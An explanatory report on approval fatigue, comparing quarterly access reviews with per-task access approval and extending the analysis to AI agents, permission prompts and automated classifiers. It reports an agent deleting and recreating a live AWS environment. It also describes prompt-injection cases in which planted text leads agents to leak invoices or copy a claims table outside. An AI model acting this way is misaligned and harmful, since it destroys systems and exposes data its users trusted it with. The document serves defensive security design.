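People who use AI agents on their own computers approve far more. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these prompts. The company says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is closer to habituation than to tiredness. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both described approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation on the security of agents.

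Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent. This figure is consistent with rubber-stamping but does not prove it, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99 per cent. Two other reviewers each approve 930, or 93 per cent. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and another 60 that she finds unclear or unnecessary. The second refuses 70 at random, which on average stops fewer than one dangerous request and so offers almost no protection. To judge a reviewer, a company needs to know how many of the dangerous requests the reviewer refused.

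Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which shows that approval depends on what people are reviewing. But a user may reject a plan merely because she prefers another approach, and that takes a different skill from spotting a dangerous command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, so the 97 per cent covers only the prompts that people still see.

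Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. It told them they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

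Habituation could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but so could fatigue, since people who have answered 50 prompts have also worked longer. The experiment had no equivalent of the unfamiliar images that Vance and colleagues used to separate the two. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command, so testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

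About 83 per cent of testers missed the command even early in the session, so repetition during it can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with habits from similar tools, and some may not have cared, since none of their own files were at risk. A developer working on her own project has more to lose and may be more careful. Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which is a reason to seek independent replication before relying on the exact figures.

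### Requests that hide the danger

Anthropic's testers saw an obviously dangerous command, but many harmful requests look ordinary, and even an attentive reviewer can approve them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

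The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a rule the user had set. The sessions were too short for much habituation or fatigue, yet volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a brief description of the next step, approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests.

Other groups saw more information. Adding the exact details of the action cut unsafe approvals to 43.3 per cent. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions cut them to 32.5 per cent. Unsafe approvals were 24.2 per cent with a fourth version, which stated the combined effect of the steps in plain words, although the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

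The typical decision took more than 30 seconds with either of the fuller prompts, compared with about 16 seconds with the conventional one, and volunteers using the fuller prompts also refused a few more legitimate requests. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 20 people per version and no analysis plan registered in advance. Still, the overall drop is large enough to suggest that missing information accounts for a good part of what looks like carelessness.

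*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fall into both groups). One such prompt was a request to run a script named setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

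An access request has the same weakness, since an intruder could type the same words the administrator would. The team leader would need to see the fault report, or hear from the administrator by phone that she made the request.

People can also feel confident when checking is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault and rated their confidence that the work met every requirement, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers whether they feel sure is therefore a poor test of whether they are checking properly. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful,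 averaging 4.14 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it.

In the same experiment, some tasks contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail. Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. This is only a hint that vigilance fades quickly, because just six people produced those 11 cases. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better with hidden faults after an obvious failure than before one.

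Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. The study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. But the improvement is the opposite of what habituation predicts, and few approvers get such feedback. A team leader may never learn that he let an intruder through.

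The number of prompts doesn't always determine how carefully people review them either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through an imaginary day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed about 40 per cent of the seven overreaching actions and 94 per cent of the actions the task needed. They spent about eight seconds per action, but were clearly distinguishing between the two kinds.

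Another group first wrote general rules and then saw only about 11 prompts each. Their agent carried out about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, mostly because participants had chosen "ask me" as the rule and then said yes when asked. If repetition were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have been stricter. A weakness of this result is that unrequested actions aren't always unwanted. For example, nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

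Over years, approvers could also lose the skills they need to spot bad requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from research on automation that people who hand work to a machine lose the skills they need to supervise it. A team leader who has not restored a database for five years may no longer know which permissions a restore requires. He would slowly refuse fewer requests, much as he would with habituation, but neither rest nor a redesigned prompt would reverse the decline.

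### What follows for access reviews

None of these experiments tested managers doing quarterly reviews of their staff's roles, so applying the results to access reviews requires inference. A manager who confirms 200 lines in one sitting repeats the same small decision many times, so both habituation and fatigue could develop before he finishes. But reviews are three months apart, and people's attention to warnings partly recovered after one night. A manager who approves even the first line carelessly is therefore probably doing so for a reason other than habituation or fatigue.

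One possible explanation is that the names on the list are unclear. "DBO_PRD2" gives him even less information than the conventional prompt gave the volunteers who approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests. He may also trust his staff, with or without good reason.

A company could test why managers approve access they should reject by adding a few false entries to its reviews, such as a role for someone who left last year. The entries should give no real access, so that approving one does no harm. If managers catch the false entries near the top of the list but miss those near the bottom, repetition or tiredness is the likely cause, and shorter lists should help. If they miss them equally often throughout the list but catch them once each role is described in plain words, the problem was that the list was hard to understand. One manager doing four reviews a year would produce too few cases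 to judge, so the company would have to pool results across many managers. It should also tell managers afterwards what they missed.

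## Approving each task compared with renewing each quarter

Shorter lists and clearer role names would improve the insurance company's quarterly review. The company could also drop most of the list and have an approver decide each time somebody requests a role, although someone would still have to renew the list of people who may ask. A single request is probably easier to judge than a line on a list, but there are many more requests than lines, and a colleague is usually waiting for the answer. Approvers therefore may not make better decisions this way, although supporters of just-in-time access tend to assume they will.

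### Why a request is easier to judge

In a quarterly review, the team leader has to predict whether the database administrator will need the Contributor role in the next 90 days. Anyone who still has the same job probably will, so he confirms it. With per-task approval, when she asks for the role on a Tuesday evening to restore a damaged claims table, he only has to judge whether she needs it now. He can check by looking for the fault report and finding out whether she is on duty.

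Approving each task also means judging a current request, while a quarterly review can miss recent changes. According to Microsoft, Entra takes a snapshot of people's access when a review opens, and later changes appear only in the next cycle. If a colleague receives a role on the second day of a quarterly review, nobody will review that access for another three months.

This advantage exists only if the approver checks the reason and ticket. PIM accepts any text as a reason and any number as a ticket number, so a hurried approver learns little more from "restore claims table" than a manager renewing access each quarter learns from "DBO_PRD2".

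A mistaken approval also does less damage when the team leader approves each task. If the team leader renews a role that nobody needs, it stays usable for another 2,160 hours, whereas a mistakenly approved two-hour request lasts two hours. The damage from accidents falls roughly in proportion to the time, but the damage from theft falls much less, because an intruder who gets a powerful role for two hours can use it to create a permanent account.

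The strongest argument for approving each task is that it protects the database when nobody answers a request, such as when the approver is on holiday. An unanswered PIM request lapses after 24 hours and the administrator gets no access, whereas under automatic renewal she keeps the role when the quarter ends.

Periodic reviews can also deny access by default, since Entra can remove access when a reviewer doesn't respond, including in reviews of privileged roles. But Microsoft warns that if the company also applies results automatically, everyone could lose access to a resource because the reviewers failed to respond. A company that lost all the administrators of its claims system this way would probably change the setting. An unanswered request stops only one person from doing one task, and that person can call the approver. So the strict default is easier to keep with requests than with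 reviews.

### What it costs to ask every time

Suppose a company has 40 administrators who each request access three times a day. With about 60 working days in a quarter, approvers would make 7,200 decisions. If the same administrators instead held 1,200 rights between them, a quarterly review would take 1,200 decisions. At two minutes per decision, approving the requests would take 240 hours a quarter and the review would take 40.

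Nearly all of the 7,200 requests will be genuine. If one request in 10,000 is false, the approver sees a false one about every four months, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. A quarterly list probably gives the reviewer more to find. If one right in 20 is no longer needed, he has 60 to remove, and removing them may keep him in the habit of reading the list. But each of those unneeded rights is less dangerous than an intruder's request.

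Like a manager doing a quarterly review, the approver hears about wrong refusals but seldom about wrong approvals. The approver also has less time to decide. The manager's deadline is days away, while a customer may be unable to make a claim until the approver answers.

If requests become too much trouble, the company may stop requiring approval altogether, like the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* who switched off their prompts. An Owner who is tired of complaints can turn off the approval requirement, though an approver can't.

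### When the requester is the only check

If a role has no approver, the administrator in effect approves her own requests. After a few weeks, she may activate Contributor every morning as part of signing in, choosing the longest window the settings allow and giving the same reason as the day before.

Her habit gives her the role even when she doesn't need it. If she activates it for eight hours on each of 60 working days, she can use it for 480 hours, or 22 per cent of the quarter, although her restores may take only six of those hours. This is a different problem from a careless approver, because nobody was reviewing the requests.

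Adding an approver may not break this habit, because he could get used to approving her request each morning just as she has got used to making it. A shorter maximum window would reduce the exposure whatever they do. The company could also compare her activations with what she did during them, and ask why she activated a role 60 times but used it to change something only three times.

The distinction also affects how far the evidence on AI agents applies here. In those experiments, the person answering the prompt usually wanted the agent to finish its work, so they were more like an administrator activating her own role than a team leader approving someone else's request. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles so that the person overseeing a decision doesn't benefit from approving it. This is hard to arrange in a small team, where the approver may later need the requester's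 approval.

### A model of an approver who tires

How much does the larger number of decisions matter? Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person reviewing an AI agent's actions who becomes less reliable as decisions accumulate. The formula for the reviewer's reliability is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the decision's place in the sequence, C is the reviewer's capacity (the number of decisions he can make before he starts to tire), and r(n) is the chance that he stops a dangerous action at decision n. With a capacity of 50, he stops every dangerous action among his first 50 decisions. His reliability then falls by two percentage points with each decision, to 60 per cent at the 70th and 20 per cent at the 90th, where it stays.

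Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software. The set deliberately contains many hard cases. For 83 of the actions, Turan judged that the agent should either get a person's approval first or not go ahead at all. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the simulated reviewer saw the rest.

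A dangerous action can get through if the software scores its risk too low to trigger a review, or if the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Lowering the threshold for review reduces the harm from scoring errors but increases the harm from reviewer errors, because the reviewer sees more actions. If a person reviews every action, scoring errors no longer matter, but reviewer fatigue is at its highest.

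| Reviewer's capacity | Dangerous actions that get through when the reviewer sees everything | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Share of actions the reviewer sees at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

With a capacity of 50, the best review rate is 72 per cent, or 90 of the 125 actions. About 18 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 32 when the reviewer sees all 125.

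Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and, as the paper makes clear, did not measure any people. Because the simulation assumes that each decision beyond the 50th makes a reviewer worse, reviewers naturally do better with fewer. It shows how large the effect could be if people tire this way, but not whether they do. When the calculation treats the reviewer as perfect, the cheapest policy is to send almost every action for review. The argument for sending fewer therefore depends on how quickly real people tire.

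Two features of the data also limit what one can conclude about access requests. Of the 83 dangerous actions, 52 needed approval but were not forbidden, so a careful reviewer might have approved some of them, and counting those approvals as failures overstates the harm. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all access requests are harmless. This difference probably strengthens the case for selecting which requests to review, because approvers spend most of their effort on requests they didn't need to see.

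Someone who wants a bad request to go through can also raise the number of requests on purpose.

### A worked comparison

Turan's formula can be used to compare the quarterly review with task-by-task approval if we add an assumption about rest, because the formula does not include recovery. Suppose that one person makes all the decisions, has a capacity of 50 and recovers completely overnight.

An approver who reviews 1,200 rights in five working days makes 240 decisions a day. He would catch all the rights he ought to remove among the first 50, an average of 59 per cent among the next 40, and 20 per cent among the remaining 150. His average for the day is (50 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 150 × 0.2) ÷ 240, or about 43 per cent.

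Forty administrators who make three requests a day produce 120 decisions. The approver's reliability on the first 90 is the same as before, but it is 0.2 for only the last 30, so his average is about 0.66. If the company writes rules that settle the low-risk requests automatically and only 20 a day remain, he stays below his capacity and his reliability is 1.

On these assumptions, task-by-task approval beats the quarterly review, and approval with rules beats both. But this ranking is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

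| Change to the example | Quarterly review | Approval of every request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| The review takes 24 working days instead of five | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Six managers share the review | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Half the rights lapse before the review because their holders don't confirm them | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Each administrator makes eight requests a day | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| The approver tires after 10 requests instead of 50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
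| Even a fresh approver recognises only 45 per cent of false requests | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Nobody recovers overnight | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Software settles five in six decisions under both systems | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The quarterly review does badly in the original example mainly because one person does it all in a week, though nothing requires that. If six managers each review 200 rights over the five days, each makes 40 decisions a day, and by the formula they make no errors. A company can also shorten the list, as in the three-stage review that Microsoft describes, where managers review only the people who say they still need access.

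Both systems can also benefit from rules. Microsoft sells access review software that examines sign-ins, changes in peer groups and unusual patterns of access, and highlights the entries that need attention. If such software decided five in six entries correctly, the reviewer would have 40 left to decide each day. The gain from 0.66 to 1 in the example therefore comes from sending fewer decisions to a person, which a company can do without approving each task.

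The assumption that reviewers recover fully overnight favours task-by-task approval, but it is doubtful. People's attention to security warnings recovered only partly after a night's rest. The reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues also became more lenient, though the typical one did only 17 reviews in about seven months, far too few to tire Turan's reviewer on any single day. If habituation made them more lenient, it built up over months.

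If reliability never recovers, the approver who handles 120 requests a day spends nearly the whole quarter at a reliability of 0.2, and his average is slightly below the reviewer's. Even with automatic approval, the remaining 20 requests a day add up to 1,200 over 60 working days. That is as many decisions as in the quarterly review, so the average reliability would be the same, 0.25. Actual recovery is probably partial, and nobody seems to know how large it is for access requests.

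The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The volunteers who saw a conventional permission prompt stopped only 45 per cent of unsafe requests, and they had little time to tire. If access approvers started from the same rate, their average would be 0.30. The quarterly review would also need correcting, because a manager who can't understand a role's name won't judge it correctly even on the first line. There is no comparable measurement for review lists, so this assumption could bias the result in either direction.

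An average also assumes that a false request is equally likely at any point in the day, but an intruder can choose when to ask. After 90 decisions, the approver's reliability is 0.2, compared with an average of 0.66 for the day. In a quarterly review, an intruder normally can't choose where an entry appears on the list.

### What the reliability figures leave out

A quarterly reviewer looks for rights that their holders no longer need, while a task approver looks for requests that are false or currently unnecessary. Even a perfect review would confirm the database administrator's role, because she needs it a few times a quarter, and an intruder in her account could then use it at any hour.

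Approving each task can protect better against a stolen account than a quarterly review, even when the approver is poor and the reviewer makes no mistakes. An approver who stops one false request in five has a 20% chance of blocking an intruder's first attempt. If the account has a standing role that the manager correctly renewed, the intruder can use it without asking anyone. Even if the approver refuses nothing, the company still gets short access windows, protection against accidents and a record of each activation.

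Task-by-task approval can do worse than renewal because people respond to the extra work. If waiting for approval makes their work difficult, administrators may ask for broader roles so that one request covers several tasks, or use the emergency account. The company may also make more people eligible, and refusing one request in five doesn't compensate for six times as many eligible accounts. Managers may become less careful if they believe that somebody examines each request.

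The approver matters less to the argument for just-in-time access than the automatic withdrawal of the role. A company can get most of the reduction in hours of access by shortening windows and removing standing roles, without any approval. An approver is worth adding where one false request would do great harm and he has the information to recognise it. If he also has to approve everything else, he is less likely to recognise a false request.

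### The closest experiment

No published study appears to compare approving each task with renewing rights periodically, although a company may have run one privately. The comparison above is a calculation from an assumed curve, so its figures are not estimates of how real approvers perform.

The closest experiment to this comparison is Yan's study of 113 people who supervised an agent through an imaginary day. It compared approving each action with setting rules in advance, which somewhat resemble standing rights. In a third group, an AI model reviewed the agent's 18 actions first. It let 8 run and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request.

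This is close to the selection that Turan recommends, and every unrequested action triggered a prompt. Participants blocked 54 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group prompted for every action, even though these actions should have been easier to notice when they made up 7 of 10 prompts instead of 7 of 18. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

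Turan's formula also predicts no improvement here, because neither 10 prompts nor 18 would tire a reviewer with a capacity of 50. But it gets the starting point wrong, since these people let through about half of the unrequested actions after answering only a few prompts, although some of those actions may have been welcome. Selection can help an approver stay attentive, but it can't give him information or standards he lacks.

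People in the rule-writing group were also reluctant to decide in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For actions that read private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Every such action that day went beyond the user's request, so "never" would not have blocked anything the user had asked for, but participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rules. A company that tries to reduce its approver's load may choose "ask" for the same reason and find that most requests still reach the approver.

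The rules didn't save much time over the single day either. Participants who wrote rules spent 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing them, and those who approved every action spent 142. The difference was too uncertain to show that the rules saved time, although Yan expects them to save more when people use the same rules for longer.

### Remedies for an overloaded approver

Showing the approver more information has the most direct experimental support of the remedies. It more than halved unsafe approvals among the volunteers described earlier, but added about 14 seconds to each decision. That is manageable for 20 requests a day but may not be for 120, where it would add roughly half an hour, so this remedy works best together with one that reduces the number of requests.

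Automatically approving low-risk requests gives the largest improvement in the worked example, but the benefit depends on how well the rules sort requests, because any false request that looks low-risk is approved without anyone seeing it. If the approver catches every false request that still reaches him, the company does better with rules than with 120 manual approvals as long as the rules approve fewer than about 34 per cent of the false requests. That margin is generous for random errors, but less so against an intruder who knows the rules and can write a request to fit them.

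People also disagree about what counts as low risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, and the cautious one 45. These reviewers were simulated, but an operations manager and a security officer could easily differ as much. The company would have to settle the disagreement before writing the rules, preferably with conditions that software can check. For example, it could approve a request automatically if it covers one database for less than two hours and matches an open fault report that someone other than the requester filed.

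Yan suggests that a system could learn rules from past approvals. If a person repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. If a team leader approved everything without paying attention, rules drawn from his record would automatically allow requests he had never properly considered. Yan's version avoids part of this danger because the person has to confirm the proposed rule, but confirmation adds no protection if he gives it as carelessly as he approved the requests.

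A random check of the automatic approvals would show whether the rules work. If the approver reviewed five of the 100 automatic approvals each day, he would make 25 decisions a day, well within his capacity of 50.

If two approvers divide the 120 requests equally, each handles 60 and the average reliability in the formula rises from 0.66 to 0.98. With three approvers, it rises to 1. Having two approvers alternate days would not change the formula's result, because the person on duty would still face 120 requests and the example already assumes that he recovers overnight. Alternating would help only if recovery took longer than a night.

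Yu and colleagues recommend rotation based on their data, but did not test it. They found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, as one would expect if time spent reviewing causes the problem. Among reviewers who had dealt with several AI agents, approval rose by an average of about nine points for each of three agents and fell for a fourth, though the fourth result is based on only ten cases. If reviewers carry their leniency from one agent to another, moving an approver to a different team's requests may not refresh him, and he may need a break from approving altogether. The company would then have to train more people who understand what a restore requires.

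The company could test the approver by planting requests that he should refuse. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. Like the false entries suggested earlier for access reviews, a planted request should give no real access if approved. One a day would add less than 1 per cent to the approver's work. After 60 tests, the company would know his success rate to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish an approver who reads the requests from one who doesn't.

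Tests also make false requests more frequent and show the approver mistakes he would otherwise seldom discover. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants found more hidden faults after learning how their first attempts had turned out, though practice may explain some of the gain. But if the tests all look alike, an approver could learn to recognise them without getting better at catching other false requests. He may also resent them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge his performance.

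Without tests, the company has little evidence of whether an approver is careful. Yu and colleagues suggest examining long runs of approvals by one person. But if only one request in 10,000 is false, a perfect approver would also approve thousands in a row, so a long run alone does not show how carefully he reads.

PIM requires approvers to write a justification for each decision, while Entra's access reviews let the organisation decide whether to require one. Hospital staff who had to give a reason for overriding access rules often picked one without thinking, and an approver who writes "OK" 120 times a day is doing the same. A reason might work better if it had to include something that isn't in the request, such as the time the fault began, which the approver would have to look up in the fault report. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar measure for high-stakes decisions, a question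 such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Both ideas are plausible, but neither seems to have been tested on access requests, and both take time that an overloaded approver doesn't have.

Practical 365's *Don't Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* mentions another check in PIM. When one of a role's approvers approves a request, all of them receive an email naming the one who did. A colleague could then notice a bad approval and have the role removed before the window ends. With 120 requests a day, though, people stop reading these emails too.

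The company could stop accepting requests once the approver has handled 50 in a day, which would keep his reliability at 1 in the formula, but the other 70 would still need a decision. If they wait until the next day, a damaged table stays damaged overnight and the backlog grows. If they go to a second approver, the limit becomes a way to share the work, and the company needs enough approvers to cover the day's requests.

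Administrators would also adapt to a limit on requests. Fifty requests among 40 people is little more than one each, so a person who used to make three two-hour requests would make one for the longest window available, with a scope wide enough for anything that might come up. The approver would make fewer decisions, but each would cover a whole day's access for no particular task, which is a one-day renewable grant. A limit on the number of requests therefore needs equally firm limits on their length and scope, and an exception for urgent repairs.

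## Letting an AI agent ask for access task by task

Suppose the insurance company wants an AI agent to repair damaged database tables at night, so that its database administrator can sleep. The company can't make the agent eligible for the Contributor role and let it activate the role for each repair, as it does with her. As with the nightly backup program, the problem is that Microsoft excludes applications, service principals (the accounts that represent applications in a company's directory) and managed identities from eligibility "because they can't perform the activation steps".

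That reason fits a backup program better than an AI agent. An agent can choose a scope and a duration, look up the fault report and write a more informative reason than "test". It can't complete the second factor, and the company shouldn't help it do so. A confirmation on the administrator's phone is evidence that she is present, but if the agent could answer the prompts itself, a confirmation would show only that the agent was running.

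The company could instead give the agent an active assignment with an end date, as it can for the nightly backup, but giving an agent the same standing role is riskier. The backup program runs the same steps every night, while an agent chooses its own steps and can choose badly or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file.

### What Microsoft offers agents now

Microsoft has made Entra Agent ID, a separate type of account for AI agents, generally available. It is part of Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May, though many of these may be idle or have few rights. According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, these accounts help companies distinguish an agent's actions from those of employees and ordinary software, and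 keep agents out of the most critical roles.

Microsoft says agents can't be given the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator role. It describes the roles they can hold as lower-privileged, but these include Exchange Administrator, which controls a company's email. Agents can't hold custom directory roles either, which prevents a company from creating a dangerous role for an agent, but also from creating a narrow one when no built-in role fits the task.

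These limits cover the directory but not the customer database, where Azure resource roles control access. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests in which agent identities could receive Azure roles as powerful as Owner. Microsoft advises companies to assign an agent Azure roles only on the specific resources it needs, but companies must apply that limit themselves.

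The feature closest to access on request is the access package, a bundle of rights with rules about who may request it, who must approve and when the access ends. According to Microsoft, an agent can request a package itself, its sponsor can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. A company can require up to three stages of approval. Packages for agents can contain group memberships, directory roles and permissions to use other software. To include the Contributor role on the database, the company would have to assign that role to a group and put membership of the group in the package.

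Whether this counts as just-in-time access depends on the settings. An administrator fixes the package's contents and duration in advance, so the agent requests "database maintenance" rather than the right to restore one table. If the package lasts 90 days, the agent has a renewable grant. If it expires quickly and the agent requests it again for each repair, this is much closer to what PIM gives administrators.

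As a package's end date approaches, the agent's sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension if the rules permit one. The extension may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access.

Microsoft requires each agent identity to have at least one sponsor, a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. Sponsors have no technical control over the agent, so a sponsor is likely to know why the company has it, but perhaps not what the Contributor role would let it delete. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the sponsor role exists so that a company can find out who is responsible for an agent, and that certain groups can also be sponsors. A sponsor group of forty people would make it harder to tell who is responsible.

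Companies can grant permissions to an agent directly instead of through an access package, but Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that this "creates standing privilege that persists indefinitely". An administrator can also grant permissions once on the template a company uses to create its agents, and every agent made from that template inherits them. This avoids repeated consent prompts, but an agent that only drafts reports may receive the same rights as one that edits records.

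Microsoft's guide to agent authorisation doesn't mention eligible assignments, so a reader can only infer whether an agent can have one. The guide says each agent identity "has a service principal or a user" in the directory. Azure excludes service principals from eligible assignments, so an agent with a service principal presumably can't be eligible. The wording of the exclusion doesn't cover an agent with a user account, but that agent would still face activation steps designed for a person. A company should therefore plan as if only people can be eligible.

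Microsoft is planning something closer to zero standing privilege for agents. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* describes a planned feature named Dynamic Permissions. An agent would start with no permanent rights and receive only those its task needs, for as long as the task lasts. It could never have more access than the person using it, and the system could reduce or revoke its rights partway through.

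### Borrowing a person's rights

Many agents have no rights of their own and use those of the person who runs them. Microsoft supports this through delegated permissions, which an employee grants so that an agent can act for her within the limits of her own access. Those limits are tight when the agent arranges meetings in her calendar, but very loose when she is an engineer who controls a live system.

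An interruption at AWS in December 2025 illustrates the danger. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon confirmed that it affected one service, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China.

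Amazon disputed the explanation. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts.

On either account, the role allowed far more than the work required. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But its reply shows why an agent's default of asking first is weak protection, since the access controls were supposed to prevent the damage when that step failed. Amazon said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A role without the right to delete would have prevented the deletion, but a short activation window alone would not have, because an agent can delete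 an environment in the first minute.

### Proving identity and granting authority

An engineer's standing role both identifies her within the company and gives her authority over its systems. An agent that signs in as her gets her identity and her authority. The alternative is to give the agent a permanent identity that carries no authority, and to grant authority separately for each action.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for separating authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines whether a requested action is allowed, so an agent can prove its identity and still lack authority for a particular request. The review recommends making the authorisation decision each time an agent tries to read or affect something outside the model,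 such as a file, a message or a database.

The separation matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because one person sets the task, a model chooses the actions, other software holds the credentials, and a service carries out the command. If the software holding the credentials has more permissions than the person who set the task, a request can make it use them for someone who has no right to them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

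Suppose the insurance company's monitoring system detects a damaged claims table at 2:10 a.m. and files a fault report. The repair agent signs in with its own identity. Signing in proves which agent it is and lets it send requests, but it can't yet read or change anything in the customer database.

The agent asks to restore the claims table from the midnight backup and cites the fault report. A separate authorisation service checks that this agent handles database repairs, that the report is open and names this table, and that the agent did not file the report itself. The request passes, so the service issues a credential that works only for this restore and expires after 30 minutes.

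A gateway in front of the database checks each command against the credential before passing it on. The restore matches, so the gateway lets it through. The company's log then records the agent, the fault report, the command, the outcome and the name of the employee who put the agent in charge of repairs.

Suppose an attacker has planted a line in an error log telling the agent to copy the claims table to an outside address. The agent reads the log and tries to obey. Its identity is still valid, but its credential doesn't cover copying, so the gateway refuses. If the agent had been using an engineer's broad role, the copy might have succeeded.

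As with PIM, attackers still have some permanent targets, in this case the agent's key and the authorisation service's power to issue credentials. An approval can also become outdated before the agent uses it.

Individually harmless actions can also cause harm in combination, as when the agent in Hossain and colleagues' study copied raw invoices into an ordinary-looking report. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations and enforcement while the agent is working among the main unresolved gaps. They also found few documented deployments in which a company can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let someone contest it afterwards.

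### A person, a rule or a model

The checks at 2:10 a.m. were rules. Rules give the same answer to the same request, take a fraction of a second to run, and don't change their result because of a well-written reason. But they cover only situations somebody foresaw. Suppose the restore fails because the storage is full, and the agent asks to delete an old backup to make room. If no rule covers this, the service refuses and the table stays damaged until morning. If the company writes a broader rule to avoid such delays, the agent may delete the only good backup.

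A person could judge the unforeseen request better by finding out which backups the company still needs. But the team leader would have to wake up, and an agent can make far more requests in a night than he could examine. A model could read the request and its context in seconds and judge a case that no rule covers, but it would sometimes be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence the text it reads.

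The choice can depend on the action. The company could use rules for the restore, use a model for requests that no rule covers, and wake the team leader for anything that destroys data it can't recover. This works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are irreversible, and if the model can't override the requirement to call him.

### The classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to approve actions. Anthropic introduced it after finding that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's original post on the feature, low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files within the project, go ahead without a check. Riskier ones, such as running most commands, go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. A quick first pass stops anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reviews the stopped actions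 and can release them.

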